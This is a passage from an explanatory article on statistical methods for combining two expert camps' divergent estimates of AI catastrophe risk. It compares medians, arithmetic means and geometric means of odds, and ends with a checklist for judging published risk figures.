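If the gap doesn't come from independent evidence, neither multiplying the groups' odds nor extremizing is justified. Extremizing also requires a starting point, which the groups disagree about. The geometric mean of the odds for 20% and 0.12% corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Doubling its distance in log odds from a starting point of 50% gives 0.03%, while using a starting point of 0.1% gives 23%.

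That leaves a plain average, but the arithmetic mean of the same two estimates is 10.1%, six times the geometric one. The result also depends on how many people from each camp a survey includes. Suppose everyone in one camp says 20% and everyone in the other says 0.12%:

| Share of the panel in the concerned camp | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.12% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
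| 50% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 12.0% | 2.9% |

The median jumps from one camp's answer to the other's when the majority changes. In the evenly split panel, both the median and the mean are 10.1%, although no panelist gave an estimate close to that.

The disagreement looks more like a clash of outlooks than random errors in reading the same evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean, but nothing in the debate supports weighting the two outlooks equally. Someone who gives the concerned outlook a 10% chance of being right should put the probability of catastrophe at 2.1%, and someone who gives it an 8% chance would get about the same answer as the geometric mean. Reporting the two outlooks' estimates separately and letting readers choose the weights is more honest than reporting only the arithmetic mean of 10.1% or the geometric mean of 1.7%.

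The choice of average hardly matters for the groups' longer-term forecast. They estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds are both about 35%.

### Questions to ask about a published figure

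1. What exactly has to happen, and does AI have to cause it? Extinction, permanent loss of control and the deaths of a tenth of humanity need separate estimates.
2. What are the deadline and the conditions? An estimate that assumes rapid progress or no regulation has to be combined with the probability of that condition.
3. Who answered, and how did the organizers find them? Adding a few people from one camp can change a median completely.
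4. Is it a mean, a median or something else, and how widely do the answers vary? The researchers' median of 5% came from answers that ranged from 0% to 100%.
5. When did people answer, and whose estimates had they already seen? The 2026 panel finished three months before Coxon's post. Some of the summit attendees had read one another's memos before answering.
6. What would each person say on the public evidence alone? If the answer is about the same as their final estimate, they have little private evidence and a plain average is reasonable. If it is very different, they should explain what else they know.
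7. What would change their minds by a given date? Forecasters can't wait for extinction to settle the question, and a market can't pay the winners, but they can name earlier events that their view makes likely and the opposing view makes unlikely.
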